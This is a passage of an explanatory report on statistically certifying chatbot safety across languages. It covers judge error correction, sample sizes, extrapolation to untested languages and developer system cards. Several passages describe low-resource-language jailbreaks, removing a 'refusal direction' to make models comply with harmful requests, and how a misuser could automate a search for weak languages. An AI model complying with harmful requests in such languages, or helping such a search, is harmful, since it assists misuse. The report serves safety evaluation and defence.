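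A judge's accuracy also depended on which agent it was grading. On the Swahili fraud tasks, the larger judge disagreed with humans on 19.5% of the larger agent's results and 40.3% of the smaller agent's. Accuracy also varied with the type of task. In Japanese, one judge was more lenient than humans on malicious requests, passing an agent on 58% of them when humans passed it on 44%, but much stricter on tasks with hidden instructions, passing 29% when humans passed 58%. A tester therefore needs to check the judge on the language, agent and type of task that the safety claim covers.

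Seah and colleagues caution against relying on exact figures. With 156 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks, and the results come from a single run. Translation broke some tools, for example when a name changed in the task but not in the tool that looks it up. Graders also disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it.

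### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's flags come from two sources, the real failures that it catches and the safe responses that it flags by mistake. Therefore:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automated judges. Suppose a judge flags 3% of a chatbot's Swahili responses. If its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 99%, the estimated failure rate is 0.02/0.59, or about 3.4%. If the specificity is instead 97%, false alarms account for all the flags and the estimate drops to zero.

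*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes the judges used by an education company, found that when real failures are rare, a false-alarm rate of just 1% could produce false alarms that far outnumber them. At that rate, a perfectly safe chatbot would have a 95% chance of failing a test that allows no flags in 299 responses. This is easy to fix at this scale, because a human can reread all the flagged responses, which would number only about three per language.

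Missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with the responses that the judge passed. If a judge catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is half the true rate. If that judge flags none of 299 responses, this shows that the measured rate is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2%. Showing that the true rate is below 1% would take 598 responses without a flag.

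Some judges do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of AI agents that handle customer transactions and estimated its sensitivity at about 20%. With that sensitivity, no flags in 299 responses would be consistent with a true failure rate of 5%. The paper also points out that the Rogan-Gladen correction does not help when there are no flags. If the judge also raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is zero divided by the sensitivity, which is zero however low the sensitivity is. A tester can still compute an upper bound on the true failure rate, but only with a reliable estimate of the sensitivity.

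### Measuring sensitivity with known failures

To measure a judge's sensitivity in Hausa, the tester needs Hausa responses that humans have identified as failures. Suppose there are ten and the judge catches all of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 74% would also catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the judge catches at least 74% of such failures.

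The judge's sensitivity and the rate of flags are both uncertain. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. If the judge catches ten out of ten known failures, the tester can then conclude that its sensitivity is at least 69%. If it also flags none of 299 responses, the tester can conclude that the true failure rate is below about 1.8%.

The next table gives the approximate number of responses that a judge must grade to show that the true failure rate is below 1%. The numbers apply if humans reread every flagged response and confirm none of them as failures.

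| Known failures | Judge catches all | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 530 | 660 | 1,970 |
| 20 | 440 | 540 | 1,350 |
| 50 | 400 | 470 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 380 | 450 | 920 |

Going from 10 known failures to 50 helps a lot, especially with a mediocre judge. Going from 50 to 100 helps much less.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal test for claims of this kind. Like prediction-powered inference, the test combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels, but it estimates the judge's two error rates explicitly.

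1. Humans and the judge both grade a small random sample. This gives estimates of the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f, which is 1 − specificity.
2. The tester converts the tolerance t into the rate of flags expected from a chatbot exactly at the tolerance, t′ = f + (s − f) × t.
3. The judge grades a large set of N responses. The chatbot passes if the observed rate of flags is below t′ by at least 1.645 × √(t′(1 − t′)/N + t²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and safe responses in the human sample.

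The first term under the root is the uncertainty from the judge-graded set, and the other two come from the human sample. One simulation by Feng and colleagues used a 25% tolerance, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the human labels include 20 failures and 80 safe responses, and the judge catches 18 of the failures but also flags 8 of the safe responses. The chatbot then passes if its corrected failure rate is below about 18.7%. With the human labels alone, the limit would be 17.9%. The 10,000 judge labels make little difference because about 98% of the remaining variance comes from the human sample.

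Feng and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of toxic comments and one of chatbot responses. The method confirmed true claims more often than human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Neither method matched an ideal test that was given the judge's error rates in advance. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

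They also derive a condition for when using the judge improves on the human labels alone. At a 1% tolerance, a judge that raises no false alarms must catch more than 80% of failures if the chatbot fails on 0.5% of prompts, and more than 99% if it fails on 0.1%. A safer chatbot needs a better judge because a random human sample contains fewer of its failures, which leaves the judge's sensitivity more uncertain.

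The formula can also give false confidence when failures are rare. If the human sample contains three failures and the judge catches them all, s(1 − s) is zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. Catching three out of three shows only that the sensitivity is at least 37%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation can be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

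### How many human labels a language needs

For a single test at a 1% tolerance, the simplest approach is to have humans grade every response instead of the judge, whether the test uses 299 prompts or 773. Human graders make mistakes too, but if they miss 10% of failures, the bound rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Checking a judge's sensitivity by random sampling takes a very large number of human labels. If a chatbot fails on 0.5% of Hausa prompts, finding 20 failures would take about 4,000 labels, many times more than the 299 needed to test the chatbot directly. Sampling only the responses that the judge passed doesn't help much, because showing that fewer than 1% of those are failures takes another 299 labels.

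Even a large audit can contain few failures. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had humans check 5% of about 60,000 responses, or roughly 250 per language. If 5% of those were unsafe, the judge's sensitivity in each language would be estimated from about 12 cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in estimating how often fine-tuned models fail at certain tasks. When the same number of labels was used on ordinary random samples, most of those samples contained no failures.

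Testers therefore have to collect failures deliberately. They can take them from an older or less safe model, provoke them with jailbreaks, or ask native speakers to write them. These failures may be easier to catch than the real ones. A judge may flag every blatant set of instructions for fraud and still miss the responses that open with a warning, which were the most common problem in the joint test of ten languages. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* found a related problem with some of its methods, which estimate a model's failure rate from failures produced under conditions that make them more common. The estimates could be far too low or too high when these failures had little overlap with the model's real ones.

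Using known failures in English to check a judge's sensitivity in Hausa takes less work, but it assumes the judge is equally good in both languages. The Telugu payment scam shows how that assumption can fail. Translating the English failures into Hausa and having a native speaker check them is better, though it leaves out failures specific to Hausa.

About 50 known failures per language is probably a reasonable target. Two native speakers should grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. If the judge catches 45 of the 50, it must grade about 470 new responses with no confirmed failures to support a 1% tolerance. For 20 languages, this requires 1,000 known failures and rereading a few flagged responses, while testing every language directly requires 5,980 human labels. The saving may be small, since finding or writing a realistic failure in Hausa takes much more work than grading an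 ordinary response.

A judge saves much more human labeling when the tolerance is stricter. A 0.1% tolerance would take 2,995 human labels per language without a judge. With a judge that catches 45 of 50 known failures, it would take the same 50 failures and about 4,700 judge-graded responses, although someone would still have to write that many Hausa prompts. A developer can also reuse the known failures to check a new judge. When the chatbot changes, the developer should add examples of any new kinds of failure, because the old set doesn't test whether the judge would catch them.

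## What tested languages say about untested ones

Enough prompts and a well-checked judge can show that a chatbot meets a 1% tolerance in Hausa, but that result covers only Hausa. For the thousands of untested languages, the evidence is the list of languages that passed, so the sample size is the number of languages on that list, no matter how many prompts each one had.

### Ten languages are a sample of ten

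Suppose a developer draws ten languages at random from the world's 7,000, and the chatbot meets the tolerance in all ten. Each language is one observation that either passes or fails, so the formula for prompts with no failures also works for languages.

| Languages drawn at random, all passing | Share of all languages that could still fail (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
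| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten tested languages all pass, up to about 1,800 of the 7,000 languages (26%) could still exceed the tolerance. Using a million prompts in each would not change this. Using few prompts makes the bound slightly worse, because an unsafe language can pass its test by luck. If the chance of that is 5%, the bound rises from 26% to 27%.

A developer with a fixed budget should spread it over many languages rather than test a few with more prompts each. Testing 59 languages with 299 prompts each takes 17,641 prompts, enough to test ten languages with about 1,760 prompts each. If every language passed, the first plan would put an upper bound of about 5% on the share of failing languages, and the second would put it at 26%.

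These bounds count every language equally, whether it has a thousand speakers or a hundred million. To bound the share of people affected instead, the developer can draw people at random and test each one's first language. If ten people are drawn and all their first languages pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 26% of people have a first language that fails. A language drawn twice counts twice but needs testing only once.

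### Nobody draws languages at random

Even these bounds are too generous, because testers choose languages that have data and annotators. The government institutes had native expertise in all ten languages they covered in their first joint test. Traits that make a language easy to test, such as plentiful text and many educated speakers online, probably also make models safer in it.

Kanepajs and colleagues estimate that over 90% of languages are low-resource. If so, a tester who samples only from the rest is drawing from at most 700 languages. Ten passes would limit the failing share of those 700 to 26% but would place no limit on the other 6,300, so about 93% of all languages could still fail.

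### Predicting the failure rate in a new language

A hierarchical model can predict a failure rate for a language in which no prompts were tested. The language's own data then has zero weight, so the estimate is the group mean or the value predicted from the language's features.

This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. The tester knows the group mean only approximately, and the new language will differ from the mean by an unknown amount. If the tester has measured the rates in m languages precisely, and those rates have a standard deviation of s, the 95% upper limit for one new language is

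mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

The value t comes from Student's t distribution and is 1.83 for ten languages. The 1 under the root accounts for variance between languages, and 1/m accounts for error in the mean. Leaving out the 1 gives a much lower limit, which applies to the average language. The table uses a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Languages tested | Upper limit for the average language | Upper limit for one new language |
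|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

As the tester adds languages, the limit for the average approaches 3%, but the limit for a new language never falls below 6.3%, because testing more languages doesn't reduce the differences between them. For a chatbot with an average failure rate of 0.5%, a new language would probably meet a 1% tolerance only if the standard deviation between languages were about 0.3 percentage points or less.

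Even if the limit is correct, about one new language in 20, or 350 of 7,000, would exceed it. If the rates followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the worst language's rate would be between 10% and 11%. It would be higher if the distribution had heavier tails.

The calculation also assumes that the languages are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect the new language to do better or worse than the tested ones. This is guaranteed if the languages are drawn at random, but not if they are chosen because data and annotators are available.

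Data from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) show how badly the assumption can fail. The study tested three open models with 572 harmful prompts in 23 languages, 17 of them high- or medium-resource and six low-resource. Suppose a tester had seen only the results for the 17 and used the formula to predict the share of harmful prompts each model would fail to refuse in a new language.

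| Model | 95% upper limit predicted from the 17 languages | Observed in the six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 13.8% to 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 56.5% to 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 55.2% to 90.2% |

All 18 results were above the limit. If the languages had been exchangeable, about one in 20 results would have been above it. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. All six have millions of speakers, and Google Translate supports them. Most untested languages have far less text than these.

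### Resource level, family and script

A tester can weaken the assumption by adding features of each language, such as its resource level, to the statistical model. Low-resource languages then need to be exchangeable only with other low-resource languages. This works if the tester has results from several of them, but extrapolating from better-resourced languages is risky. In Aziz and colleagues' data, resource level predicted the direction of the change in failure rates, but extrapolation underestimated its size. Gemma failed to refuse 5.5% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 7.5% in medium-resource ones. Another increase of the same size would give 9.5% in low-resource languages, but the actual figure was 29.7%. The same extrapolation gives 37% for Qwen and 44% for Llama, compared with actual figures of 71% and 68%.

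Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested a larger Qwen model in three languages that multilingual safety tests rarely include. The resource classes in the table run from 0 (least resourced) to 5.

| Language | Native speakers | Resource class | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
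| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

The failure rates follow resource class but not the number of speakers. Language family can also be a poor guide to them. Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers of the two can largely understand each other, though Tajik uses the Cyrillic script. The smaller Qwen model that Aziz and colleagues tested failed to refuse 33% of harmful prompts in Persian, while the failure rate in the Tajik study was nearly 60 points higher. The two studies used different graders, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

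Language features that predict average difficulty well may predict a particular model's scores poorly. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this on mathematics questions by leaving out one language at a time and predicting its scores from the others. Language features explained 92% of the variance between languages' average scores, but only 23% of the variance in how individual models deviated from those averages. The predictions were off by about 3 points for a language's average and 6 points for a single model's score in that language. A developer needs to predict the score of a particular model, and a 6-point error is far too large for a 1% tolerance.

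General ability in a language may not predict safety in it either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models' scores on a general knowledge test with how often attacks on them succeeded, across ten languages. Higher scores went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but after removing each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. So when a model was unusually good at a language, given its own average and the language's, that did not help predict whether it was unusually safe in it.

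These tests are a better guide than the fit to languages already in the data, such as the fit to Shah and colleagues' sycophancy results. *DEPART* (2026) predicts benchmark scores for held-out languages from similar features, but it states that even its held-out results apply only to benchmarks the model has already seen in other languages.

### Why good ranking does not limit the failure rate

Zhang and colleagues fitted their item response model to nine of MultiJail's ten languages, predicted whether each response in the tenth would be safe, and repeated this with each language held out in turn.

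They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response has a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC averaged 0.875 across the ten languages and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910. Predicting from each model's overall failure rate alone gave 0.701.

This shows that much of what makes a response unsafe carries over to a new language. If a prompt is hard to refuse or a model is weak in nine languages, the same is usually true in the tenth. The terms for specific prompts in specific languages added nothing, because a tester can't estimate them for a language with no data. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their statistical model with each prompt's average failure rate in the other languages, so a much simpler method might have done nearly as well.

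AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't show how many failures to expect. Suppose a tester predicts that a chatbot will fail on 0.5% of attempts at 90 easy prompts and 5% of attempts at ten hard ones, for an overall failure rate of just under 1%. If the true rates in the new language are 3% and 30%, the chatbot fails 5.7% of the time, six times as often as predicted. The AUC is about 0.73 in this case, and it would be about 0.72 if the predictions were right.

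In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the overall failure rate in a language depends on how hard the language is in general and how well each tested model handles it. Data from the other nine languages can't supply either term. A more useful test would compare the predicted and observed failure rates in each held-out language. Zhang and colleagues published such a comparison only for a random split, in which the training data included other responses in the same language.

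### A classifier trained on 13 languages to serve 100

A developer can also design a system to work in languages it wasn't trained on. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) presents a small safety classifier from the company Repello AI that supports 100 languages. The classifier is built on XLM-R, a text encoder already trained on ordinary text in those languages.

1. Bansal and Mishra translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the sentences in each one.
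2. They grouped the languages into eight clusters with similar averages. One cluster contains Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Somali, for example.
3. They chose one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 labelled English training examples into them.
4. They trained the classifier on these and relied on the similarity within clusters to carry it over to the other 87 languages.

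They published separate results for 14 of those 87 languages. They class 11 of the 14 as low-resource, including Hausa, Sinhala and Pashto. The other three are French, Italian and Portuguese. Of all 100 languages, including the training languages, 73 have no separate result, although some may contribute to combined scores on other benchmarks.

The larger version performed similarly across languages, with an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the 11 low-resource languages. Four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so F1 on those sets depends only on how many the classifier missed.

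| Test set | Missed in English | Missed in Hausa | Range across the 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 23% | 20% | 18% to 27% |
| StrongREJECT | 7% | 16% | 4% to 16% |
| RedTeam-2K | 29% | 22% | 21% to 31% |
| JailbreakBench (judge comparison) | 20% | 25% | 19% to 30% |

The classifier transferred well from the languages it had seen, but its performance was not close to meeting a 1% tolerance in any of them. This is evidence that it performs roughly equally across languages, but not that its failure rate is low.

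Even a perfect score on the 14 languages would leave a lot of doubt about the rest. If the 14 had been chosen at random from the 87 and all had passed, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for as many as 15 failures among the 87. But Bansal and Mishra picked the 11 low-resource languages to represent the clusters, not at random. The 100 languages all had enough online text to train XLM-R, so they represent the other 6,900 poorly.

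The tests were also machine translations, like most of the training data. Both may share unnatural phrasing, which would make new languages look easier than they are. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of untranslated harmful questions about local cultures, the larger version's F1 was 56.8, so it missed about 60% of them. These questions also covered different subjects, so translation may explain only part of the drop.

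Training on a language from the same cluster helped only modestly. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on six languages in Hindi's cluster, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. In the East and Southeast Asian cluster, Chinese training beat Hindi training by less than a point. Training on both languages was best for both clusters. Because cluster membership explains so little of the performance, a test in one language is weak evidence about the others in its cluster.

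### Shared refusal mechanisms

If a model used the same internal mechanism to refuse requests in every language, there would be a reason to generalize that doesn't depend on counting languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found evidence of such a mechanism. (They are a different group from the one behind XSafety.)

The "refusal direction" is the difference between a model's average internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful English prompts and on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse.

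The English direction also worked in 13 other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked too. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in nearly every language. This makes it plausible that safety training in English affects refusals in many other languages, including some untested ones.

A mechanism for refusing isn't enough if harmful requests don't trigger it. In the same experiments, before any intervention, Gemma 2 complied with between 0.4% and 7.9% of harmful requests in 13 of the 14 languages, but with 56.6% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% in Yoruba.

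Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, but their measure of separation is a poor predictor of failures. In Llama, the measured separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

Aziz and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, models' activations often contain information about harm, but too weakly to cause a refusal. They scored each prompt by how far its activations pointed in a direction learned from high-resource languages. These scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far better than chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and the average refusal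 rate across the three models fell from 87.9% to 43.9%.

Aziz and colleagues partly fixed the problem. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust when the model should refuse, then strengthened the signal for prompts that seemed harmful. Refusals of harmful prompts rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. A shared mechanism can therefore make a model easier to repair in a given language. The repaired model failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts, so the developer would still have to test it in that language.

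Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment in the three languages from the earlier table and concluded that universality is "graded rather than binary". Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language. Ivanova tested one model on machine translations and, without native knowledge of the three languages, checked them using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. But the results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' warning that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

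*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training on data from high-resource languages alone consistently worked less well than training that included the other languages.

Measurements in these languages are uncertain too. Two groups, Wang et al. and Aziz et al., tested the same version of Gemma on the same Yoruba prompts. One group found that it failed to refuse 57% of them and the other found 33%, probably because they used different automated judges.

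### When a misuser chooses the language

The bounds on the share of failing languages are useful for claims about ordinary use. If 5% of languages fail and few people use them, few people will encounter the problem. But someone trying to misuse the model can deliberately look for those languages.

Suppose 5% of languages exceed the tolerance, the most that 59 clean results would allow. A misuser who tries languages at random has a 51% chance of finding a failing language within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. If only 1% of languages fail, a 90% chance takes about 230 tries, which a short program could automate using a translation tool. In practice the search would be faster, because the misuser can start with low-resource languages.

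Random sampling can't rule out a single failing language. If exactly one of 7,000 languages fails, a tester has to sample 6,650 to have a 95% chance of including it. A hierarchical model's prediction has the same limitation, since one new language in 20 can still exceed the predicted upper limit.

A misuser also needs only one language in which the chatbot answers a particular request, even if the chatbot rarely fails in that language. GPT-4, for example, failed in at least one language on 27% of MultiJail's prompts, more than four times its average failure rate in a single language.

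How useful a weak language is to a misuser depends on whether they can translate the request and understand the answer, and on whether the model knows the language well enough to give real help. In Ivanova's figures for Belarusian, for example, the model failed to refuse about 24% of harmful prompts, but attacks succeeded on only 16% of prompts. In languages with very little text, a larger share of the answers may be useless.

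For misuse, the relevant languages are those that translation tools can handle and in which the model can give useful help. There are far fewer than 7,000 of these, so a developer could test every one instead of a sample. More languages would qualify as models and translation tools improve, and each would need its own test.

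## What developers report and what deployed systems show

Large developers could run most of these tests themselves, because they can afford the prompts and annotators and have records of real conversations in many languages. Outsiders can judge a safety claim only from what developers publish, mostly in system cards.

### One rate for seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian). It published the share of responses that did not help with the harm as one figure for all seven languages together. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the figure was 94.67%, with a margin of 0.73 points. With the system prompt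 from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it was 99.53%, with a margin of 0.08 points.

The failure rates were therefore 5.3% and 0.47%. Anthropic says it graded strictly, so many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural details. It also ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

With a 1% tolerance, the claude.ai result supports only one of the four claims that a developer might make:

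| Claim | Does the pooled result support it? |
|---|---|
| The average failure rate is below 1% | Yes, for this mix of prompts and languages |
| Every tested language is below 1% | No, because one language could fail on up to about 3.9% |
| No language is much worse than English | No, because there is no separate rate for English |
| Untested languages are below 1% | No, because Anthropic did not choose the seven at random |

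The 3.9% limit assumes that the prompts were split equally among the seven languages. The overall failure rate is then the average of the seven languages' rates. Since none of those rates can be below zero, none can be more than seven times the average. The top of Anthropic's margin is 0.55%, and seven times that is about 3.9%. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives a limit of 42% for any one language.

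A language with fewer prompts could do even worse without affecting the average much. If half the prompts were in English and the other six languages shared the rest equally, one of those six could fail on 6.6% of its claude.ai prompts.

Failures could also be concentrated in one subject. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If each combination had the same number of requests, the model could fail on about 53% of Hindi requests about illegal drugs and on nothing else, and the overall failure rate on claude.ai would still be 0.47%.

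Anthropic probably has enough data to make a stronger claim. It gives no prompt counts for this test, but if its margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, the claude.ai figure comes from about 28,000 responses, or 4,000 per language. A language that failed on 0.47% of 4,000 prompts would have an upper bound of about 0.7%, which is within the tolerance. The figure without a system prompt would come from only about 3,600 responses, or 520 per language. A table of prompts and failures for each of the seven languages would let readers check.

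Anthropic explains some of its results by subject. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed more often than Claude Opus 5 (5.3% against 3.7%), and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the same subject as the main reason that model's harmless rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's. A similar breakdown by language would show whether a change came mainly from Hindi or Arabic.

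### Perfect scores and missing margins

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card gives no margin for some scores, including Opus 5's 100% on harmful requests about child safety. Fable 5.1 scored 99.98% on claude.ai with a margin of 0.05 points, so its range extends above 100%. Missing margins and ranges above 100% are both typical of the normal approximation, which works badly when failures are rare.

A Clopper-Pearson bound would be more informative. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on child safety with a margin of 0.15 points, which corresponds to about 1,700 independent responses. If none of those responses were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.18% overall and 1.2% for a language with a seventh of the prompts. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the failure rate in that language is within a 1% tolerance.

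The seven languages apply to Anthropic's single-turn tests, which have one request and one response. Anthropic names no languages for its longer simulated conversations about harmful requests, child safety and self-harm, which were much harder for the model. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases without a system prompt and 94% on claude.ai. A breakdown by language would be especially useful for these longer conversations, because Onuoha and colleagues describe multi-turn conversations as the method that still worked against models in low-resource languages in 2026.

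Anthropic now tests in more languages than it used to. The single-turn safety tests in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* were only in English. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with "minimal differences" across seven languages, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. Anthropic later used the same seven languages for Fable 5.1.

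"Minimal differences" is close to a parity claim, but it needs a margin and a sample size. Suppose each language had 500 separate prompts and a failure rate of about 2%. The 95% interval for the gap between two languages would extend about 1.8 percentage points either way. The model could then fail almost twice as often in one language as in another without a statistically significant difference.

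### Languages tested for ability but not for safety

Anthropic publishes ability scores for more languages than it names in its safety tests. Its guide for software developers, *Multilingual support*, lists results in 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The table shows scores in six of these languages for Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, and for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

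| Language | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 | In the Fable 5.1 safety test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 99.6% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Korean | 99.6% | 97.0% | Yes |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | No |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | No |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | No |

Nine of the 15 languages were not in the safety test. They include Spanish, German and Japanese as well as Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Russian was in the safety test but is not in the ability table.

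A high ability score in Yoruba does not show whether Claude refuses fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in English, as older open models did, so a separate safety test is needed. *XL-SafetyBench* found that unusual ability in a language did not predict unusual safety in it. Ability can even increase the risk, because a model that knows almost as much in Yoruba as in English can probably give real help to someone misusing it in Yoruba.

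The ability test could also provide some safety data. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, together at most 1.7% of the questions for any score. These are ordinary exam questions, so nearly every block is a false positive. Anthropic could publish the share of questions blocked in each of the 15 languages as a rough measure of how evenly the classifiers treat harmless messages. This would not measure how many harmful messages the classifiers miss.

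OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also uses a knowledge test to evaluate the multilingual performance of the company's open safety classifiers. The test is a professionally translated version of MMLU covering 14 languages, and MMLU is also the exam Global-MMLU is based on. It shows whether a classifier can answer questions in a language, but not how much harmful text it misses in that language.

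Claude's behavior also appears to vary by language. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and is more rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often questions assumptions. A warmer tone does not necessarily make a model less safe. But Anthropic's safety test covers all four languages, and differences like these are a good reason to report the results for each one separately.

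### Estimating failure rates from real conversations

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company describes a pilot that used real conversations instead of written test prompts.

1. OpenAI took conversations that broadly represented recent use of the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details.
2. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each one.
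3. An automated system labelled the new responses.
4. From these labels, OpenAI estimated what share of all the new model's responses would break each of its policies.

OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, a violation rate of about 0.047%, or one response in 2,150. This rate is for the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in its products because they have further safeguards.

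This method suits a claim about the average failure rate in ordinary use. Real users wrote the messages, so there are no translation errors, and dialects and mixed languages appear as often as people use them. Each language also counts in proportion to its use, so no one has to choose weights. OpenAI's other main test of disallowed content uses difficult cases that earlier models handled badly, and the company warns that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic.

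However, the violation rate across all responses can be low even when the model often complies with harmful requests. If one conversation in 1,000 asked for harassing content and the model complied with 47% of those requests, the overall violation rate would be about 0.047%. The rate also depends on what users ask for. If Hausa speakers asked for harassing content much less often than English speakers, the model could look safer in Hausa even if it was more likely to comply with such requests in that language.

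OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last one. It notes that traffic changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the original context of each conversation. In its earlier research, the method could predict whether the true rates for a model as a whole would rise sharply. OpenAI does not mention language when describing the method, and a large increase in the rate for Hausa would barely affect the rate for the whole model.

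### Ten conversations in 100,000

Suppose 0.01% of a chatbot's conversations are in Hausa. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten of them. If all ten responses were safe, the upper bound on the Hausa failure rate would be 26%. If all ten were unsafe, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

Drawing a larger random sample is inefficient. The tester would need about three million conversations to expect 299 in Hausa, the minimum for a 1% tolerance, and nearly all the others would be in languages that already had plenty of data.

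Stratified sampling solves this problem by drawing a chosen number of conversations from each language. If 50 small languages each have 0.01% of the traffic, the tester can draw a fixed number from each and use the rest of the 100,000 conversations for the other languages. The table shows the effect when the overall failure rate is 0.047%.

| Conversations from each small language | Upper bound in one of them, with no failures | 95% margin for the overall rate |
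|---|---|---|
| About 10 (simple random sample) | 26% | ±0.013 points |
| 299 | 1.0% | ±0.014 points |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | ±0.019 points |

Taking 299 conversations from each of the 50 languages uses about 15% of the sample and widens the overall margin of error by only about 8%. Even with 1,000 from each, the overall rate is precise enough for most purposes.

The tester must then weight each language by its share of traffic when computing the overall failure rate. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of conversations in the small languages and 0.05% in the others. In the plan with 1,000 conversations from each small language, half the sample comes from languages with 0.5% of the traffic. The unweighted failure rate would be about 2.5%, while the correct overall rate is about 0.075%.

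A large service should have enough conversations for this. At ten million a day, about 1,000 would be in a language with 0.01% of the traffic, so the service could collect 299 in less than a day.

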